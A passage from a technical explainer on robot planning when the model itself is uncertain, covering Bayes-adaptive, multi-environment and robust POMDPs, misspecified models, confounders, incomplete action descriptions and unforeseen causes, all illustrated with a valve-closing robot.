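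### A prior over models

The Bayesian calculation above fixes the plan in advance, but the readings also contain information about the sensor. *Bayes-Adaptive POMDPs* (Ross, Chaib-draa and Pineau, 2007) showed how a planner can use this information by making the unknown model part of the hidden state. The robot then holds a belief about the world and the model together, updates that belief by Bayes' rule, and plans as in any other POMDP. *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Planning* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2011) developed the method further.

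With two possible sensors, the hidden state has four values, since either valve may leak and the sensor may be good or bad. Suppose c, the probability that the sensor is good, starts at 50%. If the first two readings disagree, the robot still can't tell which valve leaks, but it has evidence that the sensor is bad. A good sensor gives two different readings 25.5% of the time and a bad one 48%, so c falls to 35%. If four readings split two and two, c falls to 22%.

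The belief that A leaks now depends on both counts, not just their difference. Two readings for A and none for B give a belief of 86%, but seven for A and five for B give only 71%, because so many conflicting readings suggest a bad sensor.

The robot's best plan is now to read until one valve leads by two, but to leave if the counts reach two each. This plan is worth 1.81, compared with 1.67 for the lead-of-two plan and 1.59 for the two-reading plan.

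Usually the modeller can't reduce the possible models to two. Ross and colleagues therefore allow every possible set of transition and observation probabilities, and represent uncertainty about them with Dirichlet distributions. A Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over probabilities, specified by a list of counts. If the counts for a sensor are 17 right readings and 3 wrong ones, its estimated accuracy is 17/20 = 0.85. The counts can come from tests, or the modeller can choose them to express how sure she is.

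If the robot could see which valve leaks, it would add 1 to the right count after each reading. Since it can't, it keeps a separate pair of counts for each possibility:

| Readings so far | Right and wrong, if A leaks | Right and wrong, if B leaks | Belief that A leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17, 3 | 17, 3 | 0.500 |
| A | 18, 3 | 17, 4 | 0.850 |
| A, then A | 19, 3 | 17, 5 | 0.962 |
| A, then B | 18, 4 | 18, 4 | 0.500 |

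From the counts, the probability of two readings for A is 17/20 × 18/21 if A leaks and 3/20 × 4/21 if B leaks. These probabilities are in the ratio 306 to 12, so the robot's belief that A leaks is 0.962 after both readings, slightly less than the 0.970 for a sensor known to be 85% accurate. After one reading for each valve, the robot can be sure that exactly one of them was wrong. The counts are then 18 correct and 4 wrong whichever valve leaks, and the estimated accuracy is 0.82.

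In the general model, φ stands for the transition counts and ψ for the observation counts. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025) writes the probability of one step as a product:

P(s′, φ′, ψ′, o | s, φ, ψ, a) = P(s′ | s, φ, a) · P(o | s′, ψ, a) · P(φ′ | φ, s, a, s′) · P(ψ′ | ψ, o, a, s′)

The first two factors are the estimated probabilities of the next state and the observation, each a count divided by the total for that case. The last two are 1 if φ′ and ψ′ are the old counts with 1 added to the entry for what just occurred, and 0 otherwise.

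An experiment that improves the counts is valuable because the counts affect later decisions. In the example with two sensors, a robot that learned its sensor's type before starting would follow the lead-of-two plan with a good sensor and leave with a bad one. The job would then be worth 3.20 instead of 1.81, so this knowledge is worth 1.39. A single test reading on a valve that is already known to leak adds only 0.08, which is less than its cost of 1. But if the robot will do many jobs with the same sensor, the test result helps in each one, and the total benefit can exceed the cost of the test.

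This makes the planning problem much larger. Even when the planner can see the state, there are infinitely many possible counts. *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* (2012) notes that the planner can still find an exact solution for a limited number of steps. If the state is hidden and keeps changing, the planner must also consider the different sequences of states that could have produced its observations, each with its own counts. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* describes the full calculation as intractable.

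The planner also needs starting counts, which the standard definition takes as known. More data usually makes them less important, but under partial observability some uncertainty remains no matter how much data the robot collects. For example, the sensor may have been wired backwards, so that it names the leaking valve 15% of the time instead of 85%. Its readings would agree with each other exactly as often as those of a correctly wired sensor, so no number of readings on this machine could reveal the fault. Only the prior, or a test on a valve whose condition the robot knows, can distinguish the two cases.

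### A list of models without a prior

Safra and Tennenholtz considered planners that have a list of possible models but no probabilities for them. In *On Planning while Learning*, they describe a doctor who has a list of possible injuries and needs a treatment plan that will stabilise the patient whichever injury they have. The doctor can observe the patient's blood pressure and temperature after every action, and the effects of each action are certain once the injury is known.

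Having a plan that works for each model isn't enough, because an action that succeeds under one model may lead to a dead end under another. If the planner has an action that produces visibly different results under the two models, and another that undoes it, it can use the first to learn which model is right, return to the start and then follow the right plan. Safra and Tennenholtz prove that if the numbers of models and observable states are moderate and a plan that always works exists, then one exists that is short enough to write down and quick to check, though finding it appears to be much harder.

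Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, extend the idea to noisy observations and uncertain results. A multi-environment POMDP is a finite list of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations. Everything else may differ, including the transition probabilities, the observation probabilities, the rewards and the starting belief. One of their examples is a programme to protect an endangered bird, where several experts disagree about the effects of the available measures and nobody wants to rank the experts. The planner looks for the policy π that does best under the least favourable expert:

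maxπ minᵢ Vᵢ(π)

Here Vᵢ(π) is the value of policy π in model i. The rewards must be on a common scale, because otherwise an expert who uses larger numbers could dominate the result.

Bovy and colleagues solve this problem by turning it into a single POMDP. They add a label to every state identifying the true model. The label never changes, and the robot can't see it. An imaginary opponent called "nature" chooses the starting belief about the label to make the robot's best result as low as possible. They call this an adversarial-belief POMDP. For any fixed starting belief, it is an ordinary POMDP.

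In the table of plans for the valve robot, each plan has one value for each label, such as 6.41 and −3.08 for the lead-of-two plan. If the robot starts with probability c that the sensor is good, it can get the highest of the three plans' expected values. A prior is least favourable when it makes this maximum as low as possible. Here any c below 25% does so, giving a value of 0. The worst-case planner therefore behaves like a Bayesian with a least favourable prior.

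The same reasoning explains the starting belief of 0.5 in the original valve problem. Suppose nobody knows how likely each valve is to leak. The lead-of-two plan earns 6.41 whichever valve leaks, so it earns 6.41 whatever the probabilities are. No plan earns more when the probabilities are both 0.5, so that is the worst case for the robot. The original plan was therefore already robust to the choice of valve.

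Nature's choice is the solution to a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. A companion linear program gives the robot's strategy, which may be a random choice between several plans. Suppose the robot has no sensor and must close one of the valves. Always closing A gets it −20 in the worst case, while tossing a coin to choose averages −5 whichever valve leaks.

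For larger problems, Bovy and colleagues developed an algorithm called AB-HSVI. It adapts HSVI, a solver for ordinary POMDPs that keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value and searches for the beliefs where the gap between them is largest. AB-HSVI works as follows:

1. Use a linear program to find the worst starting belief, given the plans found so far.
2. Search forward from that belief to improve both bounds.
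3. Find the worst starting belief again, since better plans may have moved it.
4. Stop when the gap at the worst belief is small enough.

They tested it on RockSample, a standard problem in which a rover moves around a grid and uses a noisy sensor to decide which rocks are worth sampling. The robust plan earned nearly as much as the plans made for each model separately. It also earned far more than the worst result of using a plan made for one model when a different model was true. On a 3×3 grid with one good rock, finding the robust plan took 2.1 times as long as solving all the models separately for two models, 18 times for three, and 65 times for four.

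The bird problem was harder. With three states, three actions and three experts, AB-HSVI took 34 minutes when the experts disagreed about both transitions and observations. With four or five states, it didn't finish within the one-hour limit. These cases were deliberately difficult. Bovy and colleagues also generated 100 random problems of the smaller size, with experts who agreed about the observations, and solved 65 of them in under 30 seconds each. Disagreement about observations was usually easier to handle than disagreement about transitions. With four experts, for example, the algorithm solved the version with different observations in two minutes but ran out of time on the version with different transitions.

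### Ranges of probabilities

An engineer may be unable to list the possible models but know that a handle turns in between 70% and 90% of attempts. In a robust POMDP, uncertain probabilities can take any value in such a set, and the solution is again the policy with the best worst-case performance.

If the planner can see the state, it can solve the problem one step at a time. Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues (2025), in *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty*, state the equation as

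V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ min_P Σₛ′ P(s′) V(s′) ]

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward and the minimum covers all the allowed distributions P over next states. For the valve robot with a free arm and one attempt, closing was worth 6.28 at a success rate of 0.8. If the rate could be anything from 0.7 to 0.9, the robust value is 0.7 × 9.09 − 1 = 5.37.

This equation assumes rectangularity, which means that the probabilities for each state-action pair can vary independently of those for other pairs. This assumption makes the calculation much easier, but it removes any connection between the unknown probabilities of different pairs.

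Suppose the robot knows that A leaks, but not whether the valve closes clockwise or anticlockwise. One direction always works and the other never does. Closing the valve earns 10, each attempt costs 1, and the robot can see whether an attempt has worked. It should toss a coin to pick a direction and try the other one if that fails, which costs 1.5 on average. But different assumptions about nature give very different answers:

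| What nature may do | Value the robot can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Fix the working direction once, before the robot starts | 8.5 |
| Change it before every attempt, without knowing the robot's next choice | 8 |
| Change it at every attempt, after seeing the robot's choice | 0 |
| Decide separately for each direction whether it works | 0 |

In the second case the robot tosses a coin for each attempt, so it needs two attempts on average. In the third, nature can make every attempt fail. The last row is the rectangular version, which allows both directions to fail even though the robot knows that one of them works. The robust plan is therefore to leave.

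The table also shows when experiments are useful. If the direction is fixed, the robot can learn from one failed attempt which way to turn the handle. But if nature can change the direction each time, a failure gives the robot no information about the next attempt. A planner that allows for such changes will therefore see no value in learning the direction, even when it is actually fixed.

*Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024) makes these assumptions explicit by defining a robust POMDP as a game between the agent and nature. The definition specifies who moves first and how "sticky" nature's choices are, meaning whether a probability must stay the same once nature has chosen it. Modellers using existing software should check both settings, which can matter as much as the width of the ranges. Bovy and colleagues designed AB-HSVI partly because most methods for robust POMDPs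 assume rectangular sets or let nature choose again at every step. These methods can be far too cautious when applied to a finite list of models.

*Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) proves that one broad class of these problems is equivalent to a class of two-player games. The paper covers rectangular sets with finitely many corners, such as ranges, and nature chooses again at every step after seeing the agent's action. It uses logical goals, such as reaching a target or never entering an unsafe state, instead of rewards.

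Latha and colleagues turn the robust POMDP into a game by adding a move for nature after each of the agent's actions. Nature's options are the corners of the allowed set. For a success rate between 0.7 and 0.9, these are 0.7 and 0.9, and nature can produce any rate in between by choosing randomly. They also show how to turn such games back into robust POMDPs. Results about either problem therefore apply to the other, and many are discouraging. If the agent can't see the full state, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the agent can reach a target with at least a given probability. An algorithm can decide whether the agent can avoid unsafe states with certainty, but this can take exponential time. Part of the difficulty comes from the hidden state, since some problems are undecidable even for ordinary POMDPs if there is no time limit.

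Practical methods accept imperfect solutions. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024) searches only policies with a fixed amount of memory. It repeatedly finds a good policy for the current model, then finds the allowed model in which that policy does worst and uses that model in the next round.

For the valve robot with a sensor accuracy between 0.60 and 0.85, the method might start at 0.85 and find the lead-of-two plan. That plan does worst at an accuracy of 0.60, where the best policy is to leave. Leaving does no worse at any other accuracy, so the search ends. In general, the method reaches a point where neither step can improve on its own, provided that each new policy is better than the last and the second step finds the worst model. A better policy may still exist.

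Robust Sparse Sampling, a method from Shazman and colleagues, plans only for the current situation, using a simulator to sample possible futures. It shifts probability towards the worst sampled outcomes, up to a set limit. It applies only if the planner can observe the state. In two test problems where the simulator was wrong, it had far fewer catastrophic failures than ordinary Sparse Sampling and collected more reward.

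They also prove that the method can get as close as desired to the best robust value, using a number of samples that doesn't depend on the number of states. But with two actions, rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9, a shift of up to 0.1 and a permitted error of 0.3, their formula requires about 1.6 billion samples for each action at each point in a search 22 steps deep. No computer could do this, so the proof doesn't guarantee the accuracy of practical runs at these settings.

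### How much a small error can cost

A planner that uses a single model can still ask how much it would lose if the model were slightly wrong. Suppose the true model and the planner's model have the same states, actions, observations, rewards and starting belief, and that:

- the job lasts at most H steps;
- for every state and action, the two models' probabilities for the next state and observation together differ by at most ε;
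- the total reward for the job always lies within a range of width W.

ε is the largest difference in the probability assigned to any event. For a sensor with two possible readings, it is the error in the accuracy.

Now imagine running the same policy in both models. At each step, the two runs can be matched so that they differ with probability at most ε. They therefore stay identical for the whole job with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴴ. If they do, they earn the same reward, and if they don't, their rewards differ by at most W. The policy's values in the two models therefore differ by at most

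W × [1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ]

which is never more than WHε. A planner that chooses the best policy for the wrong model can lose at most twice this amount compared with the best policy for the true one. The factor of two is there because the wrong model may overrate the policy it selects and underrate the policy it should have selected.

If the robot believes its sensor is 85% accurate but the true figure is 80%, the value of the two-reading plan falls by 1.18, from 4.78 to 3.60. The total reward lies between −22 and 8, so W is 30. With H = 2 and ε = 0.05, the bound on the change in value is 2.93.

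Bounds of this kind are usually too pessimistic because they assume every error does as much harm as possible. They also grow quickly with the length of the job. With an error of 1% per step, a job of 100 steps could lose up to 63% of W. For an endless task with discount factor γ and rewards within a range of width w at each step, the same argument gives a bound of wγε/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.95, that is 380 times wε.

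The bound also covers both the error in a plan's predicted value and the loss from choosing a worse plan. At an accuracy of 80%, the lead-of-two plan is worth 5.29 instead of the expected 6.41. The robot's prediction is off by 1.12, but it loses nothing by using the wrong model because the plan is still the best one. At 65%, the robot should have left instead. Whether a model is good enough therefore depends on whether its errors change the best plan, not just on how accurately it predicts the plan's value.

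### How far the sensor can drift

A designer with a finished policy may want to know how inaccurate the sensor can become before the policy's value falls too low. For the lead-of-two plan, the sensor's accuracy can fall from 85% to about 66% before the robot would do better to leave. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, calculate such limits for larger problems.

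The user specifies a policy with finite memory and the largest acceptable loss in value. The algorithm looks for the largest δ such that changing any of the observation probabilities by up to δ never causes a greater loss. A larger δ allows every change that a smaller one does, so the worst loss never shrinks as δ grows. The algorithm can therefore start with the interval from 0 to 1, then repeatedly test the midpoint and keep the half that contains the limit.

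The results vary widely between standard test problems. This table shows the permitted change in the observation probabilities for three levels of loss:

| Problem | 5% loss | 25% loss | 85% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 0.003 | 0.015 | 0.047 |
| Crying baby | 0.027 | 0.141 | 0.498 |
| RockSample, 5×5 grid | 0.141 | 0.706 | No limit |

In the tiger problem, where opening the wrong door carries a large penalty, the policy loses a quarter of its value if the accuracy of listening falls from 85% to 83.5%. The baby problem is to decide when to feed a baby whose crying is an unreliable sign of hunger. In RockSample, the policy loses at most 35% of its value, even with the worst possible sensor.

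Kraske and colleagues solve the problem both for a fixed observation model and for one that nature can change during the job. The difference matters in their example, where a rover measures the size and texture of some sand. It can cross if the sand is large and smooth or small and angular. If the sand is large and angular, the rover would get stuck. The most harmful texture reading is then "smooth" if the rover has measured the size correctly, and "angular" if it has wrongly concluded that the sand is small. Only an error rate that can change during the job can make the harmful reading more likely in both cases. With a permitted change of 0.1, the policy's worst value is 0.852 if the model is fixed and 0.847 if it can change.

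In most of their tests, the two versions gave nearly the same limit. The valve robot shows why this can happen. A less accurate reading hurts the lead-of-two plan whatever the counts are, so nature would always choose the lowest accuracy even if it could change its choice. The version that lets nature change the model is also a safe substitute, because its limit is never higher than the true limit for a fixed model. It is also much faster, taking 6 minutes on a 7×7 RockSample grid where the fixed version took about three and a half hours. The fixed version also ran out of memory on some of the longer tiger problems.

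This analysis can help a designer choose between policies. In one case study, two policies for inspecting manufactured parts both let through about one bad part in 100. One relied on a machine with 99% accuracy, and the other was designed for a machine with about 90% accuracy. The second policy tolerated much larger measurement errors, which a comparison of their expected performance would not have shown.

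The method covers only errors in the observation probabilities, so it gives no protection against a handle that sticks more often than expected. It also assumes that a reading cannot occur in a situation where the original model gave it zero probability.

### Too cautious or too arbitrary

Critics of worst-case planning say that it sacrifices too much expected value. Under the worst-case rule, the valve robot would leave even if it were 99% sure that its sensor was good, although the lead-of-two plan would then have an expected value of 6.31. Critics of the Bayesian approach reply that the 99% needs a justification, and that an invented prior gives a false impression of precision.

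The second objection applies to worst-case planning too, because someone has to decide which models belong in the set. If the bad sensor were 70% accurate instead of 60%, the lead-of-two plan would be worth 1.90 in the worst case, and worst-case planning would choose it over leaving. The decision therefore depends on how bad a sensor the modeller includes in the set, and she may have no better basis for choosing that than for choosing a prior.

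A Bayesian often needs a less precise prior than critics suggest. Of the three plans, the lead-of-two plan is best at any confidence above 47%, so someone with 60% confidence and someone with 95% can agree on the plan. The exact prior matters near the thresholds, and it matters more in short jobs, where the robot has little time to correct it. The prior can also do harm, because a robot that confidently follows the lead-of-two plan loses 3.08 on average if the sensor is bad.

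Minimax regret avoids some of the caution without needing a prior, but adding a plan that it rejects can change which plan it selects. Suppose the robot gets a fourth plan, worth 9 with a good sensor and −20 with a bad one. The rule rejects this plan because its largest regret is 20. But adding it raises the largest regret of the two-reading plan to 4.22, while that of the lead-of-two plan stays at 3.08, so the rule now selects the lead-of-two plan.

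The worst-case rule is hardest to defend when the robot will do the same kind of job many times. A robot that leaves at once never takes a reading, so it never finds out which sensor it has. Under the rule, it won't test the sensor even before a thousand jobs, because in the worst case the sensor is bad and the test is wasted. A Bayesian with reasonable confidence in the sensor would test it and soon have records to replace the guess. The worst-case rule is easier to defend when a single failure would be irreversible, the modeller has good reasons for the limits of the set, and little is lost by taking the safe option.

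A modeller can also combine the two approaches by using a range of priors. If she is between 40% and 60% confident in the sensor, she can score each plan by its expected value at the least favourable confidence in that range, then choose the plan with the highest score. The least favourable confidence for both plans that use readings is 40%, where the two-reading plan scores 0.95 and the lead-of-two plan scores 0.72. The robot should therefore take two readings and close a valve only if they agree. A multi-environment POMDP can represent this case with two environments that differ only in their starting beliefs about the sensor.

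## When a cause or an event is missing from every model

Bayesian and worst-case planners both choose a plan using a set of models that someone has written down. They can allow for a bad sensor or a stiff handle if the modeller has thought of it, but every model in the set may leave out the same cause or event. A set that doesn't contain a true model is misspecified, and its estimate of a plan's value may be far from the actual value.

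In the valve example, every model assumes the leak is at A or B. Suppose the water comes from a cracked joint between them, and the sensor reports A or B at random. Two successive readings agree half the time, so the robot needs two pairs on average, or four readings, before one valve leads by two. It then closes a sound valve and loses 20. Its average is −24, although its model predicted 6.41.

A worst-case planner with both the good and the bad sensor in its set would have left at once and avoided the loss. But this would have been luck, since its reason for leaving would have been the sensor, not the joint.

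### Small worlds

In the 1950s the statistician Leonard Savage introduced the term "small world" for the limited set of states, events and actions that a decision-maker considers, out of everything that could matter. In *Conflict and Surprise*, Laskey (1991) explains how a small-world model relates to a larger model that nobody has time to build.

The modeller reduces the larger model to the smaller one in two ways. First, she sums out variables that don't interest her. For example, the temperature of the room may affect the sensor, but she can average over temperatures and keep the single figure of 0.85. This does no harm if she also keeps any dependence between readings that the temperature creates. Second, she conditions on assumptions, which means that she uses only the probabilities that hold if those assumptions are true. Here she assumes that either A or B leaks. If that assumption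 is false, the smaller model does not apply.

Let ε be the probability that the assumptions fail, Pₐ the small model, and Pₒ the unknown model that applies when they fail. The larger model is then

P(x) = (1 − ε)Pₐ(x) + εPₒ(x)

If ε is small, Pₐ is a good approximation before any evidence arrives. It may not remain one. After evidence e, Bayes' rule changes ε to a new value ε*, where

ε*/(1 − ε*) = ε/(1 − ε) × Pₒ(e)/Pₐ(e)

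Suppose the leak is at the joint in 2% of jobs. Two conflicting readings have a probability of 25.5% if a valve leaks and 50% if the joint does, so each conflicting pair nearly doubles the odds that the joint is to blame:

| Readings so far | Probability that the joint leaks |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0% |
| One each | 3.8% |
| Two each | 7.3% |
| Three each | 13.3% |
| Five each | 37.2% |
| Two for A, none for B | 1.4% |

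The robot can't do this calculation, because its model doesn't include the joint. Laskey points out that people adopt small models precisely to avoid working out Pₒ. The last row also shows that the evidence can mislead even a robot with the larger model. If the joint leaks, the first two readings agree half the time, and when they do, the robot lowers its probability that the joint is leaking.

### When small models approach the larger one

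A planner that can't compute with the larger model might still do well by moving from one small model to another. *The Bounded Bayesian* (Laskey, 1992) analyses a simple way to do this. The "larger world" here is a mixture of all the models, weighted by their posterior probabilities. An agent forecasts a series of events but can work with only two models at a time. It makes each forecast with its current model, picks another at random, and then keeps whichever of the two has the higher posterior probability, which depends on the model's prior and on how well it predicted all the past data.

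Laskey proves that the agent's forecasts approach those of the mixture if:

- there are finitely many models;
- one of them is correct;
- the search returns to every model again and again, without end;
- the agent remembers all the data, so that it can score a newly chosen model on the whole past.

The theorem doesn't cover how long this takes. Laskey also doubts that a real agent could meet the memory condition. If the agent instead compares two models over a trial period of fixed length and then forgets the data, its forecasts don't converge, because an unlucky run of data can always make it drop the correct model.

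For example, suppose a sensor is accurate 85% of the time, a rival model puts its accuracy at 60%, and the robot learns after each reading whether it was right. The rival model fits better than the correct one in 18% of ten-reading trials and about 1% of 50-reading trials. Longer trials therefore make an agent less likely to abandon a correct model, but an agent that starts with a poor model also keeps it longer. Laskey suggests starting with short trials and lengthening them.

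None of this helps with the cracked joint unless a model that includes it is somewhere on the list.

### Hidden causes that distort the records

A modeller often estimates her probabilities from records of past jobs. She can misjudge an action's effect from these records if some hidden cause affected both the choice of action and its result. Statisticians call such a cause a confounder.

Imagine that half of all valve handles are rusted. Technicians can see the rust, and they use a wrench on 90% of the rusted handles but only 10% of the clean ones. Their log records the tool and the result, but not the rust:

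| Tool | Turns a clean handle | Turns a rusted handle | Success rate in the log | Success rate if used on every handle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 90% | 10% | 82% | 50% |
| Wrench | 90% | 60% | 63% | 75% |

The wrench is never worse than the hand, but it looks worse in the log because technicians saved it for the difficult handles. A robot that can't see rust can't choose its tool that way, so it needs to use the last column. At a belief of 0.970, with a cost per attempt of 1 by hand and 2 with the wrench, the values estimated from the log are 6.46 for the hand and 3.73 for the wrench. The true values are 3.55 for the hand and 4.82 for the wrench, so the log favors the wrong tool. A longer log wouldn't help, because it would have the same bias.

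The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for the difference. P(turns | wrench) is the probability that a handle turned, given that the records show a wrench. P(turns | do(wrench)) is the probability that it turns if someone decides to use the wrench regardless of the usual reasons:

P(turns | do(wrench)) = Σᵣ P(r) P(turns | wrench, r)

Here r is the condition of the handle. The recorded probability is biased because it uses P(r | wrench) in place of P(r). A planner chooses its own actions, so it should use "do" probabilities for its transitions.

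Cannizzaro and Kunze (2023), in *CAR-DESPOT*, built this correction into AR-DESPOT, a POMDP planner that plans during the job by searching a random sample of possible futures. They tested the original and modified planners on a small grid where a robot has to reach a goal three squares above its start. The short route up the left side passes a magnet that, 20% of the time, turns the robot's sense of direction 90 degrees left or right. The robot can't detect this. The reward is −1 for each move, 100 for reaching the goal, and −50 for hitting an obstacle.

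The magnet also affected which moves the robot made in the data. Near the magnet, the robot's built-in reactions made it choose "up" 85% of the time when its sense of direction was wrong, but only 5% of the time when it was right. As a result, about 81% of the "up" moves recorded there happened under interference. In the records, "up" took the robot upward only 19% of the time, but it succeeds 72% of the time if the robot decides to go up regardless of its reactions.

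The planner that used the recorded probabilities mostly avoided the magnet and took a longer route, whereas CAR-DESPOT took the short one. Over 100 runs of each combination, the average discounted rewards were:

| Planner | With a model learned from data | With the true model |
|---|---|---|
| Using recorded probabilities | 0.74 | 10.81 |
| CAR-DESPOT | 21.93 | 15.54 |

The change of route is clear, but the gain in reward is less certain. Each average has a standard error of about 8 or 9. The gap of 21 in the first column is less than twice its own standard error, and the gap of 5 in the second could easily be chance. The averages vary enough that CAR-DESPOT scored 6 points higher with the learned model than with the true one, although the two were almost identical. The planners needed 150 seconds per move on a grid with 12 states.

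Cannizzaro and Kunze knew that the confounder existed, where it acted and what it affected. They learned its probabilities from 800,000 simulated records that included the magnet's effect, as if a survey team had measured it with a suitable instrument. The method can therefore handle a cause that the robot can't observe, but the modeller still has to know about it. Cannizzaro and Kunze also note that a planner could do better by using the action it is inclined to take as evidence. A robot inclined to go up near the magnet could infer that its sense of direction is probably wrong.

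A cause may also change after the modeller has finished. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, represent such changes as interventions on a causal model. Their causal POMDP describes the state by several variables, each with its own transition probabilities, and a shift alters only some of these. For a variable with m possible values, an m × m table gives the probability that the shift turns one value into another. For example, a smear on the lens might turn 20% of correct readings into wrong ones and leave wrong readings as they are. The sensor's accuracy would then fall from 0.85 to 0.68, and the modeller would not have to revise anything else.

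If the robot doesn't know which shift has occurred, it keeps a joint belief over states and shifts, much as it did for the two sensors. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that for any finite number of steps, the value of the problem is still the maximum of a set of functions linear in this belief. Many POMDP solvers rely on that property, so they can still be used in principle, but the result doesn't make the enlarged problem small. Observations may fail to identify the shift, because different tables can have the same effect on the probabilities.

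The true shift must also be in the set the planner considers. Changing the tables only moves probability between values a variable already has, so no shift can add "the joint leaks" to a variable whose only values are "A leaks" and "B leaks".

### Actions with incomplete descriptions

Modellers also leave things out of their descriptions of actions. STRIPS-style planners treat their lists of preconditions and effects as complete. In *Plan Evaluation with Incomplete Action Descriptions*, Garland and Lesh (2002) instead assume that everything on the lists is true but that some items may be missing, and they prefer plans that depend less on the lists being complete.

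Suppose the robot has to close a valve, which needs power, and wipe its lens, which needs nothing. According to the lists, it can do these in either order. Closing the valve first would fail if wiping had the unlisted effect of reopening it. If the robot wipes first, closing the valve might dirty the lens again, or wiping might cut the power needed to close the valve. In either order, each of the two actions might also have an unlisted precondition, so closing first has three risks and wiping first has four.

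Garland and Lesh's program finds these risks in one pass through the plan, from the last action to the first. At each action it checks whether an unlisted effect could undo a condition that a later step requires. An expert can remove risks by declaring, for example, that wiping never affects the power, or that the list of preconditions for closing is complete. The program can then choose the plan with the fewest risks, or weight some kinds of risk more heavily. Sometimes it chooses a plan with an apparently useless step, such as switching the power on again just before closing the valve.

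They prove that a plan with no risks can't fail, as long as the listed items are correct. To test the ranking, they generated artificial problems, hid some preconditions and harmful effects from the planner, and then checked which plans really worked:

| Choice tested | All plans | The tenth of plans with the fewest risks |
|---|---|---|
| Order of seven actions | 76.7% succeed | 87.6% succeed |
| Which of two actions to use at each of ten steps | 74.7% succeed | 85.4% succeed |

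The gain depends on problems that suit the method. Garland and Lesh generated their test problems so that between 65% and 85% of all plans would work. They had earlier tried removing details from existing test problems, but almost none of the plans worked, so ranking them would have been of little use.

Counting risks also gives a likely omission the same weight as an unlikely one. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, 2011) instead has the modeller mark particular preconditions and effects as possible, and optionally give each a probability. With K marks, there are 2ᴷ ways to complete the model. A plan's robustness is the total probability of the completions under which it succeeds.

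In one of their examples, a plan has two actions. The first would achieve the goal, but it may need a condition that doesn't hold. The second may also achieve the goal. If each possibility has a probability of 0.5, the plan fails only when the first action needs the condition and the second doesn't achieve the goal, so its robustness is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If the modeller thinks the first action is 90% likely to need the condition, the robustness falls to 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

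Trying again is pointless if a gripper has a fault that stops it from lifting any heavy ball, as with a stiff handle. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat each possible item as a hidden fact that never changes, not as a random effect. A planner for uncertain starting states can then solve the problem. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) uses the same approach for a weighted set of candidate models. Its method first looks for a plan that works in all of them. If there is none, it lowers the required probability of success step by step until it finds a plan that meets it.

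Because the number of completions doubles with every mark, later researchers looked for shortcuts. *Planning in Incomplete Domains* (Robertson, 2012) describes a planner called DeFAULT that assumes nothing harmful happens but records which omissions would make the plan fail. For a printer, it might record that the plan works unless feeding a sheet causes a jam. DeFAULT can compare plans by counting the smallest combinations of omissions that would make each one fail, which is faster than counting every completion and gave plans of similar quality. In Robertson's tests, it found better plans than a planner that ignored the gaps, in comparable time.

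In all of this work, the modeller knows roughly where her model is incomplete. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the true model is one of the completions. If she marks "wiping may cut the power" but never thinks of a cracked joint, a plan with a robustness of 1 can still fail.

### Providing for something nobody has described

The simplest way to allow for unforeseen causes or events is to add a state called "other". To use it, a planner needs estimates of how likely that state is, what observations it would produce, and what each action would be worth in that state.

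The modeller can estimate the probability of a surprise from how often surprises have happened before. I. J. Good published a useful estimate in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The probability that the next case will be of a kind never seen before is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of cases. If a log of 200 leaks contains six causes that appear only once each, about 3% of future leaks should have a new cause. The estimate assumes that future jobs resemble past ones, so it is of little use on a robot's first day in a new type of building.

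The log is less helpful for the other two questions. If the crack is halfway between the valves, the readings may be random, and a long run of conflicting readings will be evidence for "other". But if the crack is right beside A, the sensor may indicate A 85% of the time, and no number of readings could then distinguish the crack from a leak at A. The modeller must also assign a value to acting in a situation she can't describe. Closing a sound valve loses 20, but leaving might not be worth 0 if the joint is about to burst.

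A cautious default partly avoids these questions. It is a rule that makes the robot do something safe unless certain conditions hold. Suppose the robot can inspect a valve directly for a cost of 2. It might leave when the readings are tied at two each, or it might refuse to close any valve that an inspection doesn't show to be leaking. If the joint produces random readings and leaving is worth 0, the plans compare as follows:

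| Plan | A valve leaks | The joint leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Read until one valve leads by two, then close it | 6.41 | −24 |
| The same, but leave if the readings reach two each | 5.99 | −18 |
| Read until one valve leads by two, inspect it, and leave if it isn't leaking | 5.01 | −6 |
| Leave at once | 0 | 0 |

Of these plans, the original is best if the probability of "other" is below 6.5%, and inspecting is best from about 7.5% to 46%, so a rough estimate of that probability is often enough to choose a plan. Leaving after two readings each gives little protection, because half the time the first two readings agree and the rule never applies. A rule that made the robot leave whenever its belief was below 0.95 would give no protection, because its belief is always 0.970 when it closes a valve.

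*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) gives a guarantee that, under stated conditions, each run of a planner with this type of default ends either at the goal or in a certified hold. One condition is that an action has at least some fixed chance of working whenever its listed preconditions are true. If a circuit breaker can't be reset for a reason missing from the model, this condition fails and the guarantee no longer applies. A default also has to be safe in situations nobody foresaw. Holding still is reasonable for many robots but would be bad for an aircraft.

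A planner can also look for what it is missing. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, consider a decision-maker who knows she may be unaware of some useful actions. They add an action, "explore", which leaves the state unchanged but may reveal a new action. In their model, D(j, t) is the probability of discovering an action on try t if there are j actions left to find and all earlier tries have failed.

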